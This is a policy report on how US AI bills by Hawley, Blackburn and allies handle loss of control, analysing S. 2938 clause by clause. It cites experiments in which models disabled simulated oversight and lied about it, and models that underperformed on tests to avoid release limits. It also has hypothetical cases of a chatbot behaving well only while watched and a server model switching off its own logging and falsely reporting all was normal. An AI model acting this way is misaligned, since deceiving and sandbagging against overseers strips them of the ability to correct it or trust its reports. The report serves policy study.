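# Loss-of-Control Provisions in the AI Bills of Populist Legislators, 2023–2026

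## What a loss-of-control provision is, and how to test a bill for one

Some of the best-known artificial intelligence bills in the US Congress come from populist Republicans, above all Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, working with Democrats such as Richard Blumenthal, Dick Durbin and Chris Murphy. Since 2023 these bills have covered chatbots that befriend children, the use of creative work to train AI models, layoffs, and the right to sue technology companies. A few clauses address loss of control, the term AI safety researchers use for a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A loss-of-control provision is a clause that takes effect because such a situation has arisen or might arise.

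Identifying loss-of-control provisions takes some care because senators and researchers use the word "control" for different worries, and a bill's sponsors can name a danger in its opening lines without requiring anyone to address it.

### Misalignment, scheming and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. This usually happens without any ill will. Developers train a modern model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than programming its behaviour line by line, and the model may learn something they did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways this happens. Developers may set a target that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, systems trained on people's ratings of their answers became more persuasive to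 the raters without getting more answers right. Or the model may draw the wrong lesson from its training examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin.

Scheming is narrower and means that an AI system deceives its developers or operators about its abilities, aims or actions. Researchers have produced simple cases in the laboratory. Models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of ability when researchers told them that high scores would restrict their release outside the company. The experts define deception by a system's observable outputs and assume nothing about consciousness. This suits legislators because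 a court can examine a system's logs but not its inner life.

Loss of control has no agreed definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European definition does not require the loss to be permanent. This report uses the European definition because a law that applied only once recovery was impossible would come too late to enforce.

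A drafter can also define loss of control too loosely. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event on a loose reading. S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced, has a definition broad enough to cover any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Stix and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, worry that loose usage will produce false alarms and teach people to dismiss real cases. They propose three grades. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily; "bounded" loss of control is great damage that they can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

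Misalignment and loss of control often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that a system perfectly aligned with its developers stays controllable, while sufficient safety measures might keep a misaligned one under control. Stix and colleagues add that a malfunction could also trigger a loss of control, even without a misaligned goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI could cause enough disruption for humans to lose control without the AI gaining it. Loss of control can also happen slowly, as people delegate so many decisions to AI that they can no longer oversee them or take them back.

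Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence that loss of control could happen by grading 19 recent studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability of a system to copy itself. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The weak point was realism. No study scored high on how well its results would carry over to real use, and responsible laboratories may be unable to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties. The evidence covers systems available up to mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, uses research published before December 2025. Both therefore predate the events behind the hearing of 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’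 AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley proposed at that hearing to make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision.

### Harms that look similar

The simplest way to distinguish loss of control from related harms is to ask whose intention the AI system carried out. In misuse, the system carries out a person's bad intention, as when fraudsters use a chatbot to write scam messages or a hostile state uses a model to look for software flaws to exploit.

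In company misconduct, the firm intends what the AI does. On 4 August 2026 Hawley chaired a hearing on surveillance pricing, in which sellers use AI to analyse personal data and charge each customer what that customer will probably pay. According to Robert Kuttner (2026), in *The Post-Trump Republican to Watch (and Watch Out For)*, Hawley called the practice "one of the biggest scams in American history". Whether or not it is a scam, the software does what the seller wants, and an engineer checking it for misalignment would find nothing wrong. With a scheming model, the company is the one deceived. The July 2026 text of the *Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill, lists a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer as a critical safety incident.

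Harmful content, such as faked intimate images, is defined by what the output shows or tells people, and harm to children by who is using the system. An AI companion, a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, romance or emotional support, can hurt a child while working as its makers planned.

The line between loss of control and other AI misbehavior is not clean. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the chatbot misaligned because nobody intended this behavior, but it distinguishes such episodes from loss of control, which would require far greater capabilities and their sophisticated use against oversight. Loss of control would also require a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully and a deployment that gives the system an opening, such as permission to run code or access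 to an energy grid. Legislators can regulate all three conditions before control is lost, so a clause that requires tests for scheming counts as a loss-of-control provision even if no model ever escapes.

### Who counts as a populist legislator

Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser's *Populism* gives the standard academic definition of populism as a thin ideology that divides society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. A thin ideology nearly always attaches itself to a fuller one, on the left or the right. This report uses "populist legislator" more narrowly, to mean a lawmaker who presents AI policy as a defence of ordinary people against powerful technology companies and elites.

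Hawley's own words meet that definition. In a June 2026 essay for the Free Press, excerpted in *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026), he wrote that the country cannot leave its choices about AI to "the venture capitalists and the engineers in Palo Alto", and promised to "listen to the people". The essay is about who gets to set the rules, although its title, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, could pass for a researcher's warning. Hawley describes AI in it as "a tool that can be used for good or for ill". A tool has no goals of its own, so on this view the danger comes entirely from whoever uses it. Laws on misuse and misconduct rest on the same view. Whether the bills go further than the essay depends on their clauses.

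Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser observe that politicians seldom call themselves populists and that others apply the label to them, mostly as an insult. Some critics think Hawley has not earned it. *Josh Hawley's Toxic Populism*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, accuses him of "grandstanding and gimmickry". In *Just How Fake Is Josh Hawley's Populism?*, Paul Waldman points out that Hawley denounces elites but is a banker's son with degrees from Stanford and Yale, though he concedes that Hawley's bill for a $15 minimum wage has some substance. Lindsay Owens, who runs the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative and testified at the surveillance pricing hearing, told Kuttner that she found Hawley's outrage authentic and feared that Democrats would be outflanked.

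Party affiliation is no guide either. Kansas City public radio station KCUR (2025) reported that Hawley had joined Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, on a bill to cap credit card interest at 10 per cent. *The rise of AI populism* (2026), a column in The Mining Journal, described Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, as keynote speakers at the same Washington conference against AI.

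The definition depends on how lawmakers present their policy, not on their motives, because sincerity does not change a clause's legal force. Co-sponsoring one of these bills does not make a Democrat a populist. Hawley's position does put him at a disadvantage in Congress, though. Roll Call notes that his call for new AI rules sets him against much of his own party and the White House, and both have ways to block a bill.

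### How a bill moves, and how it dies

Sponsors sometimes begin with a discussion draft, which they publish for comment before introducing a bill. The draft has no bill number and is not referred to a committee. Once a member introduces the bill, it receives a number ("S." for the Senate, "H.R." for the House) and goes to a committee. In the Senate this is almost always the one committee responsible for the bill's main subject. S. 2938, for example, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

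Most bills stop in committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair chooses which ones get attention. The chair may hold a hearing, where witnesses give their views, but a bill can advance without one. The markup matters more. At this meeting, members propose and vote on amendments, then decide by majority whether to report the bill to the full chamber. Hawley chairs a Judiciary subcommittee, so he can call witnesses and attract press coverage, but only the full committee can send a bill to the Senate floor. Committees rarely mark up a bill they expect to fail, so a favourable vote shows real support among the members. The absence of a vote may reflect little more than the chair's priorities.

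A reported bill goes on the Senate calendar, the list of measures eligible for debate, and many never leave it. The majority leader can ask for unanimous consent to take a bill up, but any senator can refuse. Otherwise the Senate must vote to proceed. Opponents can prolong debate indefinitely (the filibuster), so in practice supporters need three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 votes, to end it. The House must then pass identical text and the president must sign it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but seldom does.

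The Senate does not generally require amendments to concern the same subject as the bill they amend, so a sponsor can try to attach a loss-of-control provision to an unrelated bill that is likely to pass. It therefore makes sense to track individual provisions as well as whole bills.

A Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law by its end "die", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History*. The 119th Congress convened on 3 January 2025 and ends on 3 January 2027. To continue after that, a sponsor must reintroduce the bill in the 120th, where it starts over at referral even if a committee had already acted on it.

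### Sorting the clauses

The three-step method for reading the bills is this report's own, and no committee or court has adopted it. It applies to one provision at a time, since a single bill may contain several kinds.

The first step is to sort each provision by the harm that triggers it. The second is to ask whether it would still apply if the company had acted honestly and no child or harmful content were involved. The table gives the six categories and the usual answer for each. "Frontier" models are the most capable AI models of their time.

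| Harm that triggers the clause | What goes wrong | Still applies to an honest company, with no child and no harmful content? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier misalignment | A model pursues unintended goals, deceives its operators or resists shutdown | Yes |
| Misuse and security | A person turns a model to crime or attack, or steals it | Yes |
| Company misconduct | A firm lies, hides a known danger or takes data without consent | No |
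| Content | The output itself does the damage | No |
| Minors | The user is a child | No |
| Jobs and economy | Employers replace workers, or AI distorts wages and competition | Yes |

The answer is yes for three categories, so the question alone is not enough to identify a loss-of-control provision; the clause must also be sorted into its category. The question is useful for exposing clauses that sound like protection against runaway AI but rest on something else. Suppose a bill fines any developer that conceals its model's attempt to disable a monitoring system. The clause concerns misalignment, but a developer that discloses the attempt is not fined, however dangerous the model, so the clause belongs under company misconduct. If the bill instead requires all developers to report such attempts and halt the model until they fix the cause, the duty also binds honest developers, and the clause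 is a loss-of-control provision.

Clauses are sorted by the danger they address, not by how well they would work. An honesty rule with a stiff penalty for concealment could well do more good than a vague duty to keep models under control, because regulators will learn of most misaligned behaviour from the companies that see it first. Product liability law lets injured people sue the maker of a defective product even if the maker did not lie, so a general liability clause could cover a misaligned model without mentioning one. Such a clause stays in the category of its stated trigger, with a note of what else it could cover.

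The third step is to record how far the provision got. The lowest stage is speech, where a lawmaker names the danger in a hearing, an article or a non-binding passage of a bill. The next is a definition, which binds nobody until another clause uses it. The next two are a duty, which requires someone to act, and a penalty for refusing. The last two are a committee vote and law. The scale combines the strength of the text with its progress through Congress, and one can be high while the other is low. For example, a clause with a heavy fine may never get a vote. In such cases, the record includes both facts.

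### One chatbot, two clauses

In a hypothetical example of this sorting, a company sells subscriptions to Marlow, an AI companion, and Congress is considering a bill with two clauses. The child-safety clause fines any company that lets a person under 18 use a chatbot that simulates romance. The misalignment clause requires a developer to report and suspend any model that deceives its operators or resists their attempts to correct it or shut it down.

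Suppose a chatbot called Marlow tells a 14-year-old girl that it loves her. The company built Marlow to flirt to keep subscribers, and it never checked her age. The child-safety clause applies, but the misalignment clause does not, because Marlow behaved as its developers designed it to, gave them no false information, and would have stopped as soon as they switched it off.

In a second case, the chatbot and the declaration of love are the same, but the user is 41. The company checks ages, has forbidden romantic talk and hides nothing from anyone. Its engineers have retrained Marlow to stop flirting. Marlow passes every test while they watch, flirts again once the tests are over, and omits the flirting from the logs it writes for them. The child-safety clause does not apply because no minor is involved. The misalignment clause applies in full, despite the company's good conduct. If this user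 were 14, both clauses would apply, for separate reasons.

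## 2023 to August 2025: from a licensing plan to bills on data and copyright

Hawley and Blumenthal began working together on AI in 2023, when Democrats held the Senate. Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its ranking Republican. The subcommittee held three hearings on AI between May and September of that year.

### What the senators heard and what they asked

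The first hearing, on 16 May 2023, opened with a recording in which a software clone of Blumenthal's voice read remarks that ChatGPT had written. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggested that the government license and test AI models above a certain level of capability.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records an exchange in which a warning about human extinction quickly became a discussion of jobs. Blumenthal quoted Altman as saying that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, since job losses were Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman replied about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not told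 the senators what was.

At the hearing on 25 July, Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped to invent modern machine learning, listed "loss of control of superhuman AIs" among the risks ahead. He said this could result from malicious people or from a system that developed strategies at odds with human values. He asked for licences, independent audits and much more safety research. Because he expected some developers to break any rules, he also wanted research on defences against rogue AI. He estimated that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI appearing by a factor of 100. His oral testimony in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) does not explain how he reached that number, so it is best read as a statement of how much he thought regulation could do.

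Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he had worked for a decade on how people can keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. Designers can give a system the wrong objective, he said, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The problem is worse with large language models because nobody knows what their objectives are. He proposed a kill switch that must be used if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself, and compulsory recall of any system that breaks the rules. A company might go out of business if its product had to stay off the market until it could prove that the fault would never recur, and he thought this risk would push companies to learn how their systems work.

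Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, spent most of his opening statement on biological weapons. He expected that within two or three years AI would be able to fill in the missing steps of a large-scale attack. He expected the danger from truly autonomous models to come later, though perhaps not much later, and asked for a testing regime that would eventually cover models able to replicate on their own.

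Blumenthal shared these worries. In his opening statement, he described an AI "programmed to resist any turning off" and called for a new agency to fund research on countermeasures. He asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", a term he credited to Microsoft, so that developers could shut down a system that spread like a virus. He also asked whether companies should have to report serious incidents. Amodei endorsed safety brakes, and all three witnesses endorsed incident reporting.

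Hawley asked the same witnesses different questions. He pressed Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million and at least 10 per cent of the company. He asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips, and read out the average pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT, between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. When he said that Congress had to think hard about "who controls this technology", he meant which companies own it. His "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three corporations ran AI and became governments unto themselves, a scenario in which people still control the AI.

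Late in the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for the one or two things Congress should do first. Russell wanted an agency and the power to remove dangerous systems from the market, Bengio wanted heavy spending on safety, and Amodei wanted tests. Hawley then asked whether Americans should have a property right in their personal data and be paid by any AI company that used it. That idea became a bill two years later.

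Blackburn, also a member of the subcommittee, asked about privacy and about musicians in her home state of Tennessee. She said the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman.

### The September 2023 framework

The two senators announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on 8 September 2023. It was an outline for a future law and had no bill number. Senator Blumenthal's office published the text, which has five parts.

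The first is the licensing scheme. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as the example, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants and share enforcement with state attorneys general. It would also track AI's effect on employment, and conflict-of-interest rules would limit its staff's ties to the industry.

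The liability part of Hawley and Blumenthal's plan would let the oversight body and private citizens take AI companies to court for breaching privacy, violating civil rights or causing other recognised harms. The national security part called for export controls to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. The transparency part would require developers to disclose training data and known limitations, label deepfakes and tell users when they were dealing with a machine. The last part would give consumers control over their data and set strict limits on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) for children.

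The dangers named in the framework are mostly human actions: making sexual deepfakes without consent, producing child abuse imagery, interfering in elections, and transferring technology to hostile states. Loss of control is not on the list. The phrase "safety brakes" carried over from the July hearing, but its meaning changed. In July, Blumenthal had used it for a way to stop a runaway system. In September, it referred to safeguards for companies using AI in high-risk decisions, and the examples given were notice to the person affected and a right to human review. These would help someone refused a loan by software, but they did not include a way to shut down a model that had started copying itself.

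The licensing part is harder to classify. It meets the second step of the test set out above because it would apply to an honest company even when no child or harmful content was involved. It fails the first step because it depends on the kind of model and doesn't mention what might go wrong. A regulator could have used the power to require tests for deception or self-replication, or only tests for bias. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned on AI safety, welcomed the plan in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, but said that any bill based on it must include specific criteria for which systems need a licence.

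Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The subcommittee held a third hearing on 12 September, with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among the witnesses. At the end of the year, however, Hawley tried to pass a much smaller bill that he and Blumenthal had already introduced.

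### The Section 230 bill

The US Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), introduced on 14 June 2023 as S. 1993, would have stopped companies from using Section 230 as a defence in civil or criminal cases over conduct involving their use or provision of generative AI. Section 230 shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, but it was unclear whether it also covered text written by a company's own chatbot. The bill would have kept the protection for services that remove offensive material in good faith.

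Hawley told the July hearing that the bill would protect Americans' right to vindicate their interests in court. Its effect is narrower, because it removes one defence but creates no new claim. An injured person would still need another law to sue under, such as defamation or product liability.

Under the sorting method, this is a content provision, because Section 230 mainly concerns responsibility for published material. The bill could also help someone threatened or defamed by a misaligned chatbot, since the chatbot's developer would lose its immunity regardless of its intentions. It would matter much less if an AI agent broke into a company's network, because Section 230 would seldom protect a developer sued over a break-in anyway. The bill does not require anyone to test, monitor or shut down an AI system.

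This bill also failed, although Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity wrote to Senate leaders to oppose it. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) quotes their warning that it would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation. LegiScan's *US SB1993* (2023) records no action beyond its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill died with the 118th Congress.

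### The ban on state AI laws

By 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers, and the next big fight over AI in Congress was about whether states could regulate it. House Republicans' version of President Trump's budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The Senate version was weaker on paper. It would only have kept states that regulated AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025).

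Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks wanted the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Blackburn first negotiated with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, over a shorter pause. She then offered an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, which Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, treats as the sign that the talks had failed. The amendment's operative text was "Strike section 40012." The Senate agreed to it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, in record vote 363, as listed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against, and Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on 4 July.

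Blackburn argued on the floor that Congress had failed to legislate, while states were protecting children online and protecting entertainers, broadcasters, podcasters and authors from AI copies of their voices and faces. Hawley was also among the Republican opponents. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) describes their case as a mixture of deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. After the vote, one of their allies in the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, wrote that "humans are safe for now". She and her colleagues had based their case on federalism and familiar harms, not on the rogue machines her remark seems to suggest.

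The moratorium mattered for loss of control because a ban on state AI laws would have covered states' safety rules for frontier models as well as their rules on deepfakes. Blackburn's amendment protected both. The margin is a poor measure of support for regulation, because Cruz himself must have been among the 99. His vote suggests that many senators were abandoning a lost provision after a long night of votes.

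### The July 2025 bill on data and copyright

On 21 July 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2367, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. The bill followed a hearing at which Hawley attacked AI companies, especially Meta, for training models on millions of pirated books. According to Townhall, he called this the largest theft of intellectual property in American history.

The US Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) would create a federal tort, allowing people to sue anyone who exploits their "covered data" without express consent given in advance. Covered data includes names, locations, browsing history and profiles inferred from them, as well as anything a person has written or made that is under copyright, registered or not. Exploitation includes training a commercial generative model on the data and generating content that imitates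 it.

A successful plaintiff would receive the largest of actual losses, three times the profits made from the data, or $1,000, and the court could add punitive damages and legal fees. Suppose a company trains a model on a novel without permission, costs the novelist $50 in sales and earns $200 from her book. Three times the profit is $600, so she would get the $1,000 minimum. The bill would also bar companies from forcing such claims into private arbitration or using contracts to stop people suing as a group. A link to a privacy policy would not count as adequate notice that a third party will get the data, and a service could not demand more data than it reasonably needs as a condition of use. State laws that offer more protection would stand, which is consistent with the vote on the moratorium.

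This is a company misconduct provision, because the table above puts taking data without consent in that category. Consent is the only affirmative defence in the text, so a company might be liable when its chatbot recites a private address, even if engineers had trained it not to. The bill could thus make a developer liable for harm caused by a misaligned model, but only if the harm involved somebody's data. It would not help anyone stop a model that copied itself to outside servers and resisted deletion.

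The bill has a strong penalty but has made little progress. PolicySoup's *S. 2367 (119th) Bill Overview* (2025) lists no step beyond referral to the Judiciary Committee.

Hawley gave his wider view of AI in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in early September 2025. He mainly attacked transhumanism, the ambition to use technology to overcome human limits, which he presented as the creed of a wealthy elite building AI at the expense of working people. He warned chiefly that this elite would succeed. The speech linked transhumanism to the nightmare he had described to Bengio, Russell and Amodei in 2023.

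### What the sponsors kept

S. 2367 kept the 2023 plan's right to sue and its promise that people would control their own data. It dropped the licence, the oversight body, testing before deployment, audits and incident reports. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, the announcement of the new bill from Senator Hawley's office, described the 2023 framework as guardrails "that would protect consumers", which is accurate for about half of it.

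Both senators had given reasons in 2023 for preferring courts. Hawley said that rights mean nothing if people cannot get into court to enforce them, and Blumenthal warned that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate. A right to sue also needs no new agency or budget, which must have made it easier to draft and to defend in a Republican Senate. It is a sensible remedy for stolen books, because the author can still sue after the theft and a court can assess the damages.

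Lawsuits are less suited to loss of control. Bengio had asked for liability and licences together, and Amodei wanted tests to keep dangerous models from reaching the public. A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and in the worst cases the researchers described, there might be no survivors to file one. The threat of damages can still make a company careful in advance, but only if the law applies them to the relevant failure, and S. 2367 applies them to the misuse of data. That September, the sponsors brought back testing before deployment in S. 2938, which lists loss of control among the risks to test for, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

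## September 2025: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, clause by clause

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025. It was the first of their joint AI bills to make loss of control part of a legal duty. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, require the developers of the largest models to take part, and forbid them to release those models if they refused. Much of its effect depends on the definitions in the third of its five sections.

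### Which models and companies it covers

The duties apply to an "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at a quadrillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. This threshold is fairly easy to check because a company knows how much computing it has used and officials can inspect the records. But it is a rough guide to danger. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* noted that better algorithms can make a model much more capable without a matching rise in computation, so some risky systems may fall below the threshold.

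The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution, which follows the same path as a bill. If a company trained a more capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, the Secretary could not bring it into the programme without a new law.

A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including anyone who takes steps to start a training run. Publishing a model for anyone to download counts as deploying it, so open-source developers are not exempt.

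### Six kinds of incident

The programme would mainly collect data on how likely each model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The bill lists six kinds of incident, two of which concern misalignment: a loss-of-control scenario and scheming behaviour.

Two others belong under misuse and security. One is the risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another enemy of the US government will turn an AI system into a weapon. The other is a threat to critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. The infrastructure clause applies regardless of who or what makes the threat, so it would also cover a misaligned model that shut down a power station without human prompting.

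The clause on jobs and the economy covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Civil liberties fit none of the six sorting categories well, but the rest of the clause is economic. The "and" is a drafting problem because a strict reader could require all three to erode at once, in which case mass layoffs alone would not count.

The last kind is an attempt at any of the other five. Covering attempts matters for loss of control because much of the evidence about misaligned models comes from tests in which no model escaped. A model that tried to copy itself to an outside server would count even if engineers stopped it partway through.

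The Act defines scheming as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, such as hiding its true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. Researchers use the word in much the same way. The definition would cover the laboratory models that underperformed on ability tests.

The definition of artificial superintelligence is more unusual because it includes the danger such a system would pose. A system qualifies if it has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics. These are working autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, matching or exceeding people across most tasks, and having the potential to change itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". An AI that outperformed people at everything but could not alter itself would not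 be a superintelligence under this bill.

### Seven ways to lose control

Under the Act, an AI system produces a "loss-of-control scenario" if it does any one of seven things. Two hypothetical cases show how broad this definition is.

In the first, a bookshop runs a chatbot built on a frontier model and instructs it never to use bad language. A customer coaxes it into writing a filthy limerick about the owner. A shop assistant notices, switches the chatbot off and rewrites its instructions over lunch.

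In the second case, a company uses the same model to speed up its servers. The engineers tell it not to touch the process that records its actions. The model switches that process off to free some memory, then reports that everything is running normally.

| What the AI system does | Bookshop chatbot | Server model |
|---|---|---|
| Acts against its instructions or programming | Yes | Yes |
| Breaks rules that its designers or operators set | Yes | Yes |
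| Changes operating rules or safety constraints without permission | No | Yes |
| Operates beyond its intended scope | Arguably | Yes |
| Pursues goals that its designers or operators did not intend | No | Unclear |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown | No | Yes |
| Otherwise behaves unpredictably, so as to harm humanity | No | No |

Both cases are loss-of-control scenarios under S. 2938. It is unclear whether the entry on goals applies to the server model, because speeding up the servers was the engineers' goal and only the method was forbidden. The server case also counts as scheming because the model made a false report.

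California's frontier AI law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so neither case would count on that ground. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The server model might meet that standard, but the chatbot plainly would not. Neither would meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control would be easy in both cases.

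*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defends that narrow definition by arguing that catastrophic cases need a different kind of urgency and response. Stix and colleagues, who quote the Hawley–Blumenthal wording in their survey of definitions, would probably grade both cases as "deviation", their lowest level. There is also a respectable case for a broader definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people can lose some control to AI systems far below superintelligence, which suggests that a law confined to extreme cases would miss the early ones.

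The definition determines what the Department of Energy tests for, so its breadth does not expose a company to fines for a rude chatbot. The breadth would, however, make the test results less useful. Nearly every chatbot will break some rule sooner or later, so the likelihood of a "loss-of-control scenario" would be close to 100 per cent for all of them, and the figure would not help Congress tell a vulgar model from a dangerous one. The bill leaves the department free to avoid this by reporting the seven behaviours separately or by grading them as Stix and colleagues do.

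Read literally, the wording about instructions has the odd effect of classifying a model's refusal to help an operator with a fraud as a loss of control, because the model would be acting contrary to the operator's instruction. Blackburn's later draft reused this text, so the flaws could spread.

### What a developer must do

Section 4 requires a covered developer to take part in the programme and to give the Secretary, on request, the materials needed to run it. These may include the model's underlying code, training data, interface engine, details of its architecture and training, and its weights, the numbers learned in training that in practice are the model itself. Nobody may deploy an advanced system without meeting both duties. The fine for breaking either duty or the ban is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

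The bill sets no standard that a model must pass. Suppose the department tests a model and finds that, when told its developers will delete it, the model tries to copy itself to another server in 40 out of 100 trials. The department must describe this in a formal report to the company and can recommend ways to contain the model. The company could still release the model the same day if it had handed over everything the Secretary asked for.

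The bill requires developers to take part in the programme and supply information, but a product could fail every test and still be deployed. Several press accounts described something much stricter. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model would have to meet "required safety criteria" and that companies would pay for operating without "government clearance". Biometric Update referred to "pre-market approvals", and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* to "testing and approval". FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that systems would be sidelined until the developer showed that its product complied. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, the first report on the bill, correctly said that developers would have to submit information and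 could not deploy until they had met the programme's requirements.

The mistake is understandable, because the bill does not define what taking part in the programme requires. The programme must "offer" tests, which sounds voluntary, but the Secretary can demand the weights and run the tests anyway. The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish with a model and allows no appeal against a request. A Secretary who wanted to hold up a release could therefore keep asking for more material, and the developer would be out of compliance until it supplied it. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Reason, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The procedure does not include a veto, but the Secretary could end up with one in practice.

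The same vagueness could make the law very weak. A Secretary who considered the program a nuisance could request almost nothing, and every developer would comply without effort. FedScoop noted that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put innovation ahead of guardrails, so a passive Secretary seems the more likely problem in the short run.

Some of the gaps look like oversights. The ban would take effect on enactment, but the Secretary would have 90 days to set up the programme. Read literally, the bill would bar companies from providing any model above the threshold until the programme existed, including models already on sale, because "deploy" includes providing access. A court would probably avoid that result, and a committee could fix it by adding a sentence.

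A more serious omission is that the bill defines an adverse AI incident at some length but does not require companies to report one. If the model on the company's servers switched off its monitoring six months after release, the developer would not have to disclose it unless the Secretary asked. The senators' 2023 framework had included incident reporting. Biometric Update's coverage of the bill also included a warning from Daniel Ho of Stanford, who thinks testing before deployment is important but insufficient and wants adverse events reported as well. S. 2938 also omits the kill switch and the compulsory recall that Stuart Russell proposed to the senators in 2023.

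### Training runs and internal use

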